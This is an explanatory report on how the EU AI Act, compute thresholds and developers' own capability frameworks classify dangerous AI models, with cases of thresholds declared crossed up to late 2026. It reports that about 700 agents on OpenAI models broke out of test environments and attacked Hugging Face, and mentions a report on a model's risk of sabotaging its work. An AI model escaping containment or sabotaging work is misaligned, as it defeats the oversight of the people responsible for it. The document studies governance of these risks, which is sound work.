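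A provider can still release a model classed as posing systemic risk, but it must test the model and manage and report its risks. The Commission can later restrict the model or order its withdrawal. In October 2026, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, the responsible commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, though she acknowledged that such statements might be marketing.

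Article 55 doesn't say how much risk is too much. To decide this, most providers use the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, providers of models with systemic risk must write a framework that describes how they will assess risks and decide whether these are acceptable. The framework must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

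For each of these risks, the provider defines its own "systemic risk tiers". The Code requires the tiers to be measurable and defined by the model's capabilities, though providers may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies. At least one tier must be a level that the model has not yet reached, so that the framework always has a next warning point. Because providers choose the levels, two companies could set different ones for the same kind of help with a biological weapon.

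The EU system has two triggers. The law first decides which models pose systemic risk, mostly by counting the operations used to train them. Each company then defines what counts as dangerous for its models in that category. The four risks closely resemble the dangers in the US definition, but they come from a voluntary code and apply only once a model is in the category. The companies' definitions build on thresholds that developers had already written for themselves.

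Providers that do not sign the Code can comply by other means, but the Commission expects them to explain how, for example by comparing their measures with the Code's. They may also get more requests for information and for access to their models. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine for commitments they have carried out. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. The Code is a stopgap until the EU has formal technical standards, which could replace each company's own tiers with common ones.

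### The military exclusion

Article 2 limits the scope of the whole Act. Its first paragraph, in Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* (2024), applies the Act to providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market. The third paragraph excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies to any type of organisation, including private contractors. Under the EU treaties, each member state is responsible for its own national security.

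The EU AI Act classifies models by capability but excludes AI systems supplied exclusively for defence. A company that sells one model to hospitals and to a defence ministry does not supply it exclusively for defence, so the model stays in the systemic-risk category and the company still has to assess its risks. The ministry's own targeting software built on that model would be outside the Act. The Act also seems to exclude a system that a contractor developed only for an army's cyber command, even if it was the best hacking tool in Europe. The exclusion covers AI "systems" and does not mention models, so it is less certain whether it applies when a contractor supplies a model on its own.

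### Enforcement up to December 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For the first year, the Commission could receive notifications and decide on rebuttals and designations, but it couldn't impose fines. According to the Commission's notice *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office spent that year in "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, most of which had signed the Code.

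Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, require mitigation measures, and restrict or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, the large-scale harms that the Commission expects providers of the most advanced models to address are the Code's four risks and threats to fundamental rights.

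The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to a legal article on Mondaq. The Mondaq article describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that it went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in the informal dialogues. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office must therefore have had a working idea of which providers had such models.

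The focus then shifted to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. In the best-known case, about 700 agents running on OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported similar events. The AI Office asked both companies for information and sent more specific questions in early November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen told journalists that the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

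Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted a dispute over whether the Act covers these cases at all. Some lawyers say it applies only to models on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The site adds that this broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

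The lawyers can point to Article 3, whose definition excludes models in development before they reach the market. The Commission can answer that Article 52 requires providers to notify it before training is finished, which would be odd if the rules ignored models until their release. The Commission also considers all versions from one pre-training run to be a single model, so an experimental version of a product already on sale would not be a pre-market model. For a wholly new model, though, the official's answer makes the rules depend on what the model has already done, so they would apply only after the attack.

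The scientific panel has 60 members, according to Arab48, and the Commission appointed them in June 2026, ten months after it gained the power to designate models. Nobody could have issued a qualified alert before those appointments. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel contributed questions for the two companies after a special meeting on 9 October. The questions covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the company had changed since. On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time, heard about the AI Office's first enforcement actions, and discussed its early work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

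The compute threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations as of 27 July 2026, the date of the consolidated text on the Commission's Article 51 page. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus changed other parts of the Act that month but not the threshold.

It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model below the threshold or accepted any rebuttal. There is no case of either in its notice on enforcement powers or its November report on the panel. This is weak evidence that there have been none, because Article 52 does not require the Commission to announce that it has accepted a rebuttal. The article does require it to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, but allows it to protect trade secrets in doing so.

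## How well does training compute stand in for dangerous capability?

The EU presumes that a model is among the world's most capable if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the 2023 US executive order used 10^26 to decide who had to report. These thresholds measure computation rather than danger, so they depend on the assumption that the computation used to train a model is a fair guide to what it can do.

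### Why lawmakers count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of compute thresholds. A company training a large model has to pay for tens of thousands of chips, so it works out the number of operations beforehand, and a regulator can ask for that number before the model exists. The count is a single figure and easy to calculate. Test scores, by contrast, go out of date quickly, and a developer may be able to lower a score on one test without making the model much weaker.

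Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting chips for 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million, and ten times as much for 10^26. These estimates assume a rental price they call optimistic and exclude the cost of staff and experiments.

Outsiders can also check the count, since a cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, without seeing the data or the design. But *Our latest work* from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, lists a March 2026 finding that final training runs account for less than half of research and development spending on compute. The customer's bill would therefore include many experiments that EU rules leave out, and the cloud company would need the developer's help to separate them.

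The evidence that training compute is related to a model's ability comes from scaling laws. Researchers found that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts its data, such as the next word in a text, falls in a regular way as training compute grows. Lower loss tends to go with better results on useful tasks, and a more able model can do more harm if someone misuses it.

Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk, because the links from compute to loss, from loss to capability, and from capability to harm are all imperfect. Only the first is very regular. Scores on a particular task can jump, or even fall for a while, as loss improves. The harm a capable model causes also depends on many things besides the model, such as how many people want to attack hospitals and how well hospitals patch their software.

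### The argument of 2024

Heim and Koessler therefore want compute thresholds to serve only as a first filter, picking out the models that deserve a closer look. Tests of those models should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. They compare this to US environmental regulation, in which officials carry out a full risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. Some precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft, could still start at the compute threshold, as long as the developer can drop them if the model turns out to be harmless.

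The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the existing thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Much of her evidence is about small models that beat large ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. On a public ranking of open models, the average score of the best small models rose from 38.59% to 77.15% in two years. She attributes such gains largely to better data and training techniques, many of which add little to the compute count. She also points out that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 operations as its threshold.

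Her comparisons are weaker evidence than they look. They rank models by number of parameters, but a model with few parameters can still use a lot of compute if it is trained on enough text. They also compare new models with older ones, which shows that methods improved but not that a developer could halve its compute today without losing capability. Heim and Koessler reply that with a given method, capability generally falls as compute falls, so cutting compute to avoid the rule would also make the model less capable. They accept that better methods will gradually weaken the link between compute and capability.

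Hooker also objects that the compute count doesn't distinguish models that have had safety training from those that haven't. This is the right result for capability-based designation, because the US and EU definitions deliberately disregard safeguards.

Both sides agree that compute is a poor measure of risk, but they disagree about whether it is good enough for a first filter. Hooker doubts that it is, because researchers have a bad record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody knows where to set the threshold. She would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts each year to a percentile of newly released models, and combine several measures of performance instead of relying on compute alone.

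### A model near the line

The Commission's formula estimates a language model's training compute as six operations per active parameter per training token. For each token, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Calculating how to correct the weights takes about twice as much work, which adds about four operations.

"Active" matters because many models, called mixture-of-experts models, send each token through only part of the network. Hooker complained that the rules didn't specify how to count compute for such models. The formula counts only the computation performed, so parameters not used for a given token add nothing for that token, although the finished model benefits from all of them.

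Imagine a company that trains a model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (50 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 9.0 × 10^24

This is below the EU's threshold. Training on 40 trillion tokens brings the total to 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above it, so the company has to notify the Commission, test the model and manage its risks.

The extra ten trillion tokens probably don't make the model much more dangerous. They raise its training compute by a third, which is about two and a half months of growth at the rate of the largest models, whose compute has grown about fourfold a year. If the extra tokens are ordinary web pages, the model probably gets slightly better at most things, including finding software flaws, but a test might not detect the change.

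A hundred billion extra training tokens containing examples of working attacks on software might be enough to change a model a lot, and its training compute would still be well under the threshold.

The company could also stop training at 33 trillion tokens, which would take 9.9 × 10^24 operations. Heim and Koessler are right that avoiding a threshold makes a model less capable, but the loss is small if the model would have ended up just above it. In a set of essays on legal definitions of AI, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues report the concern that developers will optimise their models to stay below the threshold without making them safer.

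### What belongs in the count

Developers now do much more to a model after pre-training, the main training run. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems such as programming tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Developers also use synthetic data and distil large "teacher" models into smaller "students".

Suppose the company uses all of these methods but still trains on 30 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning takes 8 × 10^23 operations. A teacher with 400 billion active parameters, itself trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, generates two trillion tokens for the student, and the company includes the better half in the 30 trillion. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on one, so generating all two trillion takes 1.6 × 10^24 operations.

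| What the company counts | Total operations | Above 10^25? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training only | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 9.8 × 10^24 | No |
| The same, plus the synthetic text it kept | 1.06 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The same, plus the synthetic text it threw away | 1.14 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The same, plus the teacher's own training | 6.14 × 10^25 | Yes |

All five totals describe the same finished model. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training. They argue that the scaling laws describe pre-training, that later fine-tuning usually added only about 1% more compute, and that recounting after every adjustment would be impractical. The Commission's guidelines give a total of 1.14 × 10^25. If the teacher's owner had published the text, the guidelines would exempt the compute used to generate it, and the same student would total 9.8 × 10^24, below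 the threshold.

Both totals leave out the compute used to train the teacher model. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) instead reads the guidelines as counting the teacher's compute toward the distilled model's total, at least for deciding whether the distilled model is general-purpose. Including it would add 5 × 10^25 operations, more than four times everything else in the table combined.

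If the compute used to train a teacher model doesn't count toward its student's total, a very capable student can stay under the threshold. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that the student may still fall into the EU AI Act's systemic-risk category, because the Act also allows classification by benchmarks and other technical tools. To classify it that way, the Commission would first have to know about the student.

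### GPT-5 and the missing figures

For years, the assumption behind compute thresholds fitted the best-known models well. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence of the policy on the AI news site Transformer, argued that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but was better at many useful tasks such as coding, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on all later training. Around September 2024, they learned to use reinforcement learning to produce "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that this let developers cut pre-training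 compute tenfold for the same performance. In its illustration, a developer spending $2 million on later training could match the earlier performance with $20 million of pre-training instead of $200 million.

GPT-5 may still have passed 10^25 by a wide margin, since Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that GPT-4.5 used about 6.4 × 10^25. However, GPT-5 undermines the idea that the model with more compute is the more capable one. The Commission relies on a similar idea when a provider contests its classification, because it considers how far the model exceeds the threshold.

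Epoch AI expects the drop in training compute to be temporary. While reinforcement learning was a small share of the total, developers could scale it up without adding much compute overall, but it has grown so fast that scaling it further will soon require a larger total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-5. If so, the link between compute and ability may recover, but only if the count includes reinforcement learning, which Heim and Koessler advise against.

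Outsiders can't easily check a model's training compute, because developers of closed models seldom publish it. Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10^25 operations, and it can't confidently exclude 22 more that probably fall below that line. For several of the closed models, it estimated compute from benchmark scores. When tested on models whose compute is known, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, which scored as if it had used 4.6 times its true compute.

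Such estimates are useful for a rough count of models, but they aren't evidence that compute tracks ability, because they are calculated by assuming it does. The DeepSeek-V2 error is evidence of how much developers differ in the ability they get from the same amount of compute. None of the 33 models is from DeepSeek. OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below the threshold as well, while Inflection-2, a much older chatbot model that few people would expect to be better at hacking, is one of the 33.

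The list ends in mid-2025, so it has no estimates for models released in 2026. The Commission may have received figures in notifications, but the public debate about whether compute still tracks capability relies on models that are at least a year old.

### Better algorithms and a fixed number

Even without new kinds of training, developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, several of them at Epoch AI, estimates that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. If an ability took 10^25 operations in 2024, then two years later it would take about 3 × 10^24 at the slow end of the range, 1.3 × 10^24 at the central estimate and 3.6 × 10^23 at the fast end, all below the EU's threshold. The estimate is about general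 performance on language benchmarks, so progress on a particular dangerous skill could be faster or slower.

This seems to be a reason to lower the threshold over time, but the number of models above it is growing quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, with a range of 103 to 306, and 81 above 10^26. Heim and Koessler add that falling chip prices bring smaller companies above the threshold, and the duties are a heavier burden for them. They see good reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it.

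Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall depends on what the category is for. The threshold has to rise with the frontier if the aim is to identify the most advanced models, as in the EU's definition. It has to fall if the aim is to identify models that can do a specific dangerous thing, such as finding the flaws in a hospital's records system, because models need less and less compute to gain that ability. Hooker's percentile would keep the EU's number from going out of date, but like the EU's relative definition, it would drop models that are still dangerous after better ones appear.

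### Ability bought at run time

Users can also get better results from a model by using more compute at inference, when the model runs. The model can reason for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best. Training compute doesn't include any of this. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the EU Act with the 2023 US order and finds that neither attaches any duty to inference.

A criminal group with a copy of the weights of the imaginary model with 50 billion active parameters might want to search 5,000 files of a program for flaws, making 1,000 attempts at each file and using 10,000 tokens per attempt. The search would take 5 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of the pre-training compute. At the speed the Commission assumes for a modern chip and Heim and Koessler's rental price, it would cost about $5,000, though real costs would be higher because chips tend to be less efficient when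 they generate text.

Inference compute probably adds more to cyber risk than to biological risk, because making a thousand attempts at a problem helps most when a computer can check each one. A computer can often check an attack on software by running it on a test machine. A mistake in a laboratory procedure may not show until someone tries it, so a novice could end up with a thousand plausible answers and no way to choose between them.

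Researchers disagree about how much techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model. Hooker cites work that put the gain at the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more training compute, and takes this as a reason to distrust the thresholds. Heim and Koessler cite the same work but thought such techniques unlikely to let a model skip several generations, and suggested a safety margin of about a factor of ten. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that uses more compute at inference. That hundredfold saving is well above the earlier estimates, and it may hold only for some tasks.

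The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that inference scaling threatens the use of training-compute thresholds, because users could raise a model below the threshold to the level of those above it by using more compute to run it. But he notes that a model of GPT-4's generation might not make good use of 100,000 times more inference compute, because methods for using it hit plateaus that take researchers a long time to overcome.

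Counting inference compute along with training compute wouldn't solve the problem. Ord points out that the threshold would then depend on how someone uses the model as well as on the model itself. That would make it a rule about use, since the same weights could be below the threshold when a nurse asks one question and above it when a criminal group runs them for a week. The developer couldn't know in advance which would apply.

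### Biological models

A single threshold also doesn't account for the different amounts of compute that different kinds of model need. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools, such as models that predict the shapes of proteins, need about 100 times less compute than general models. They are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for such tools, because data quality matters much more and there is little research on how these models scale.

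The 2023 US order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. At the prices Heim and Koessler use, a training run of that size costs about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. Hooker notes that the protein model xTrimoPGLM used six times that much compute and that many other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold, although none seemed clearly riskier than earlier models.

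The same threshold was also easy to avoid because it applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. A developer could keep such data just under half of the total and face the general threshold of 10^26 instead. Hooker names two existing models, Galactica-120B and Llama-molinst-protein-7b, that can work with biological sequences but probably wouldn't have counted as biological models.

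That threshold ended with the order, and the EU has no equivalent. A model that only designs proteins normally fails the Commission's test for a general-purpose model, however much compute it used. Epoch AI found no biological model above 10^25 operations. If a dangerous biological tool appears, a regulator is unlikely to learn of it from its operation count alone.

### Which errors matter for which duty

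A compute threshold can go wrong by covering a harmless model (a false positive) or by missing a dangerous one (a false negative). The harm from each depends on what developers of covered models must do.

If the only duty is to notify a regulator, a false positive means some paperwork for the developer, while a false negative leaves the regulator unaware of a dangerous model. The compute threshold should therefore be low, but not so low that officials can't read the notifications. Hooker notes that governments are already short of technical staff, and 165 models would be a lot of work for them.

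Mandatory testing costs more, but a false negative is also more serious, because nobody may look for a dangerous ability before release. For an open-weight model, finding it afterwards may be too late. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger cheap, provisional duties, and testing seems to be about the most that training compute can justify.

When a compute threshold triggers a ban or a licence requirement, a false positive can take a useful tool away from hospitals. A false negative leaves a dangerous model on open sale, and buyers may wrongly assume it is safe because the law doesn't restrict it. Raising the threshold produces more false negatives and lowering it produces more false positives, so bans and licence requirements need a direct test of the dangerous capability.

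False positives are also easier to correct than false negatives. The EU lets a provider argue that its model doesn't belong in the category, and a company with a harmless model has an incentive to do so, while a company with a dangerous model below the threshold has no similar incentive to come forward. The Commission can designate that model on its own initiative, but someone has to test it first, and nobody was required to report it.

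## How do AI developers set capability thresholds, and which have they declared crossed?

The company that built a model usually tests whether it is dangerous. Developers compare the results with capability thresholds they wrote themselves. Anthropic published the first version of its threshold policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed later that year, and Google DeepMind became the third in May 2024. All three have since changed their thresholds.

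### What a framework contains

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compares the policies of 12 developers. In most of them, the developer names a danger, such as biological weapons, and describes a level of ability at which a model would make that danger severe. The developer tests how close its models are to that level and commits to applying certain safeguards once a model reaches it.

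The policies describe each threshold in only a sentence or two, so much depends on the tests. Yet only seven of the 12 policies address how to elicit a model's full capabilities, and nine cover how often to test. Eight include conditions for halting development. All 12 explain how the company may update the policy.

The developer also chooses which dangers to include. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five criteria that OpenAI adopted in April 2025: a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. The measurability criterion excludes any harm that nobody knows how to test for. In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would handle it in other ways, such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning.

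Three months later, the EU's Code of Practice made harmful manipulation one of its four compulsory risks. Companies now tend to cover their legal duties in a separate document. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for its duties under California's law and the EU's Code, and kept its Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond its policy. As a result, a company's best-known thresholds may not be the ones a regulator holds it to.

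### The thresholds for biology and cyber

The table paraphrases thresholds from three companies. Anthropic's come from the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's from the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, and Google DeepMind's from its September 2025 wording. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's short names for its two chemical and biological thresholds.

| Threshold | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
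| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | None |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replaces scarce expertise, so that a well-funded team could develop and use a novel weapon without recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists | None |
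| OpenAI, High | Gives novices with basic relevant training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating known threats | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without a person | Finds unknown flaws and builds working attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal |
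| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

The lower biological thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI are similar. Both concern somebody with some scientific training, and both concern weapons that people already know how to make.

The upper thresholds differ more. Anthropic's CB-2 depends on whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist for a team with, for example, millions of dollars and some recent PhDs. OpenAI's Critical threshold depends on what the model enables an expert to do. A model that helps a leading virologist create a pathogen she could not have created without it, but is of little use to a team without her, could meet OpenAI's threshold while remaining below Anthropic's.

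Uplift is always measured against a baseline. OpenAI compares a novice using the model with a novice using the tools of 2021, before chatbots were widely available. Anthropic's baseline for its CB-2 threshold is a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023, but it states no baseline year for CB-1.

A baseline fixed in the past prevents earlier dangerous releases from making new ones look harmless, as they would if a company compared its new model with those already on the market. With a 2021 baseline, a model that gives a novice serious help with anthrax stays above the threshold even if five rivals offer the same help. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities is relative, so it lacks this protection.

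Like the 2023 US order, these definitions give no numbers for words such as "meaningful" and "significantly".

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, although the company restricts cyber abilities. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic released one version of its November model, Claude Mythos 5.2, only to vetted organisations through verification programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research. A company can therefore hold back a model over a danger that its main framework doesn't name, without having made a public commitment about when it will do so.

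### Whether safeguards count

OpenAI first asks whether a model has reached a capability threshold, then whether severe harm is likely in actual use, given the safeguards in place. A model at the High threshold can go on sale once OpenAI judges that safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

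Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise defines its critical capability levels by the danger a model could pose without additional mitigations. For all these companies, a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents changes what the company may do with a model but not the model's category. The US order of 2023 and the EU rules work the same way.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) reserved its highest category for a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and whose risk Meta could not mitigate in the planned use. Better safeguards could therefore move a model out of the category. Two companies with equally capable models could report different levels if only one took safeguards into account when classifying its model.

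Google DeepMind also tries to act before a model reaches a critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning evaluations and says it applies some safety and security measures before a model reaches a threshold, as part of normal development. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the addition but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

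### The crossings on record

Developers have declared several thresholds crossed, or possibly crossed, since May 2025. These are the main cases at Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Date | Model | Threshold | What the company claimed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's threshold at the time for weapons help to people with basic training | Could not clearly rule it out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI, High in biology | Treated as High, as a precaution |
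| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI, High in cyber | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, Critical in cyber | Could not rule it out |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, Critical in cyber | Meets the threshold |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, CB-1 and CB-2 | CB-1 but not CB-2 |
| 10 November 2026 | No particular model | Anthropic, AI research | Met, based on expected future models |

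A developer may designate a model as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it has crossed a capability threshold. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user, it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it still applied the safeguards for its High capability level. OpenAI gave a similar account of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in its system card, the safety document released with a model.

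Testing may give a developer good evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, good evidence that it lacks the ability, or neither. A developer makes a precautionary designation when it has neither and decides to treat the model as if it had the ability. This policy makes sense when missing a danger would do far more harm than adding an unnecessary safeguard. If developers waited for proof, they would release every model they were unsure about with weaker protection.

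Safeguards burden legitimate users, such as biologists whose questions a filter refuses. A government that reads "High" in a system card also can't tell from the label alone whether the model has the capability or the tests were inconclusive. As models approach a threshold, the capability will be hard to rule out in more of them, so the label may come to reflect the limits of testing more than the models' abilities.

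OpenAI made two different claims about Astra, 25 days apart. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, given expert assessments and internal evaluations from the preceding few days, the company could not rule out that the model had Critical ability. By 1 September, OpenAI had gathered more evidence and run further evaluations, and its *Path to Astra* concluded that, "with the right tools and access", the model could find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level. This was still OpenAI's own judgment, but the company was now claiming that Astra had the ability rather than that it could not be ruled out.

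Unlike OpenAI, which had applied a label without proof, Anthropic (2026) determined in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's AI research threshold. It admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It then published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, although Anthropic's policy required one only if a model crossed the threshold.

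### A threshold set at exactly two

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI research, because if AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, every other dangerous ability could arrive faster than the company can prepare for it. A model could meet this threshold if it were able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. It could also meet the threshold through "dramatic acceleration", meaning that Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate.

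The policy defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years of normal progress in one. In its example, a normal year brings a threefold increase in training compute and a threefold improvement in the efficiency of algorithms, which together make a ninefold effective increase. Doubling that rate therefore means an 81-fold increase in one year (9 × 9), rather than an 18-fold one.

The doubling must also hold relative to both the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI. Automation, rather than more staff or chips, must plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Anthropic added that last condition in July 2026, explaining that steady overall progress would not count, even if AI tools were making up for a slowdown elsewhere, because there would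 then be little reason to expect runaway acceleration.

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and reported on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The threshold is inside that interval, so it is unclear from this estimate whether Anthropic had crossed it.

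People with access to much of the same data, including METR's own staff, disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, even though the policy defines it unusually precisely. Anthropic's public risk report for August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from the unredacted version and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards no. In November, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that the threshold looked already crossed (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

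Anthropic announced its decision in the prospectus for its stock market listing. In its filing of 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that it had already failed to notice one in the past. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reported that, in this second filing, the company said it might soon reach the threshold but had not placed any current model above it. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

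In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic judges that this model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true because one is about a model and the other is about a trend. Counting expectations is sensible because benchmark scores reveal a speedup in research only after the research is done, so a company that waits for them will decide too late.

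But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test result. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the future models or the amount of acceleration Anthropic expects from them, and that METR could not publish some of the forecasts it saw because of Anthropic's redactions. The decision also leaves a gap in the policy. Several duties apply to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as models that Anthropic concludes have crossed this threshold. One is a full outside review of any risk report that covers such a model and has significant redactions. If Anthropic has met the threshold but no model has crossed it, it is unclear whether that duty has begun.

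### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's original policy contained the strongest consequence in any of these frameworks. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could still deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were ready.

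On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0. One column now lists plans the company expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and another lists more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. For a model at CB-1, for example, Anthropic plans to keep filters, controlled access for trusted users and security measures at least as strong as its current ones. It recommends that all developers make a strong argument that using the model or stealing its weights will not make small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

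Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

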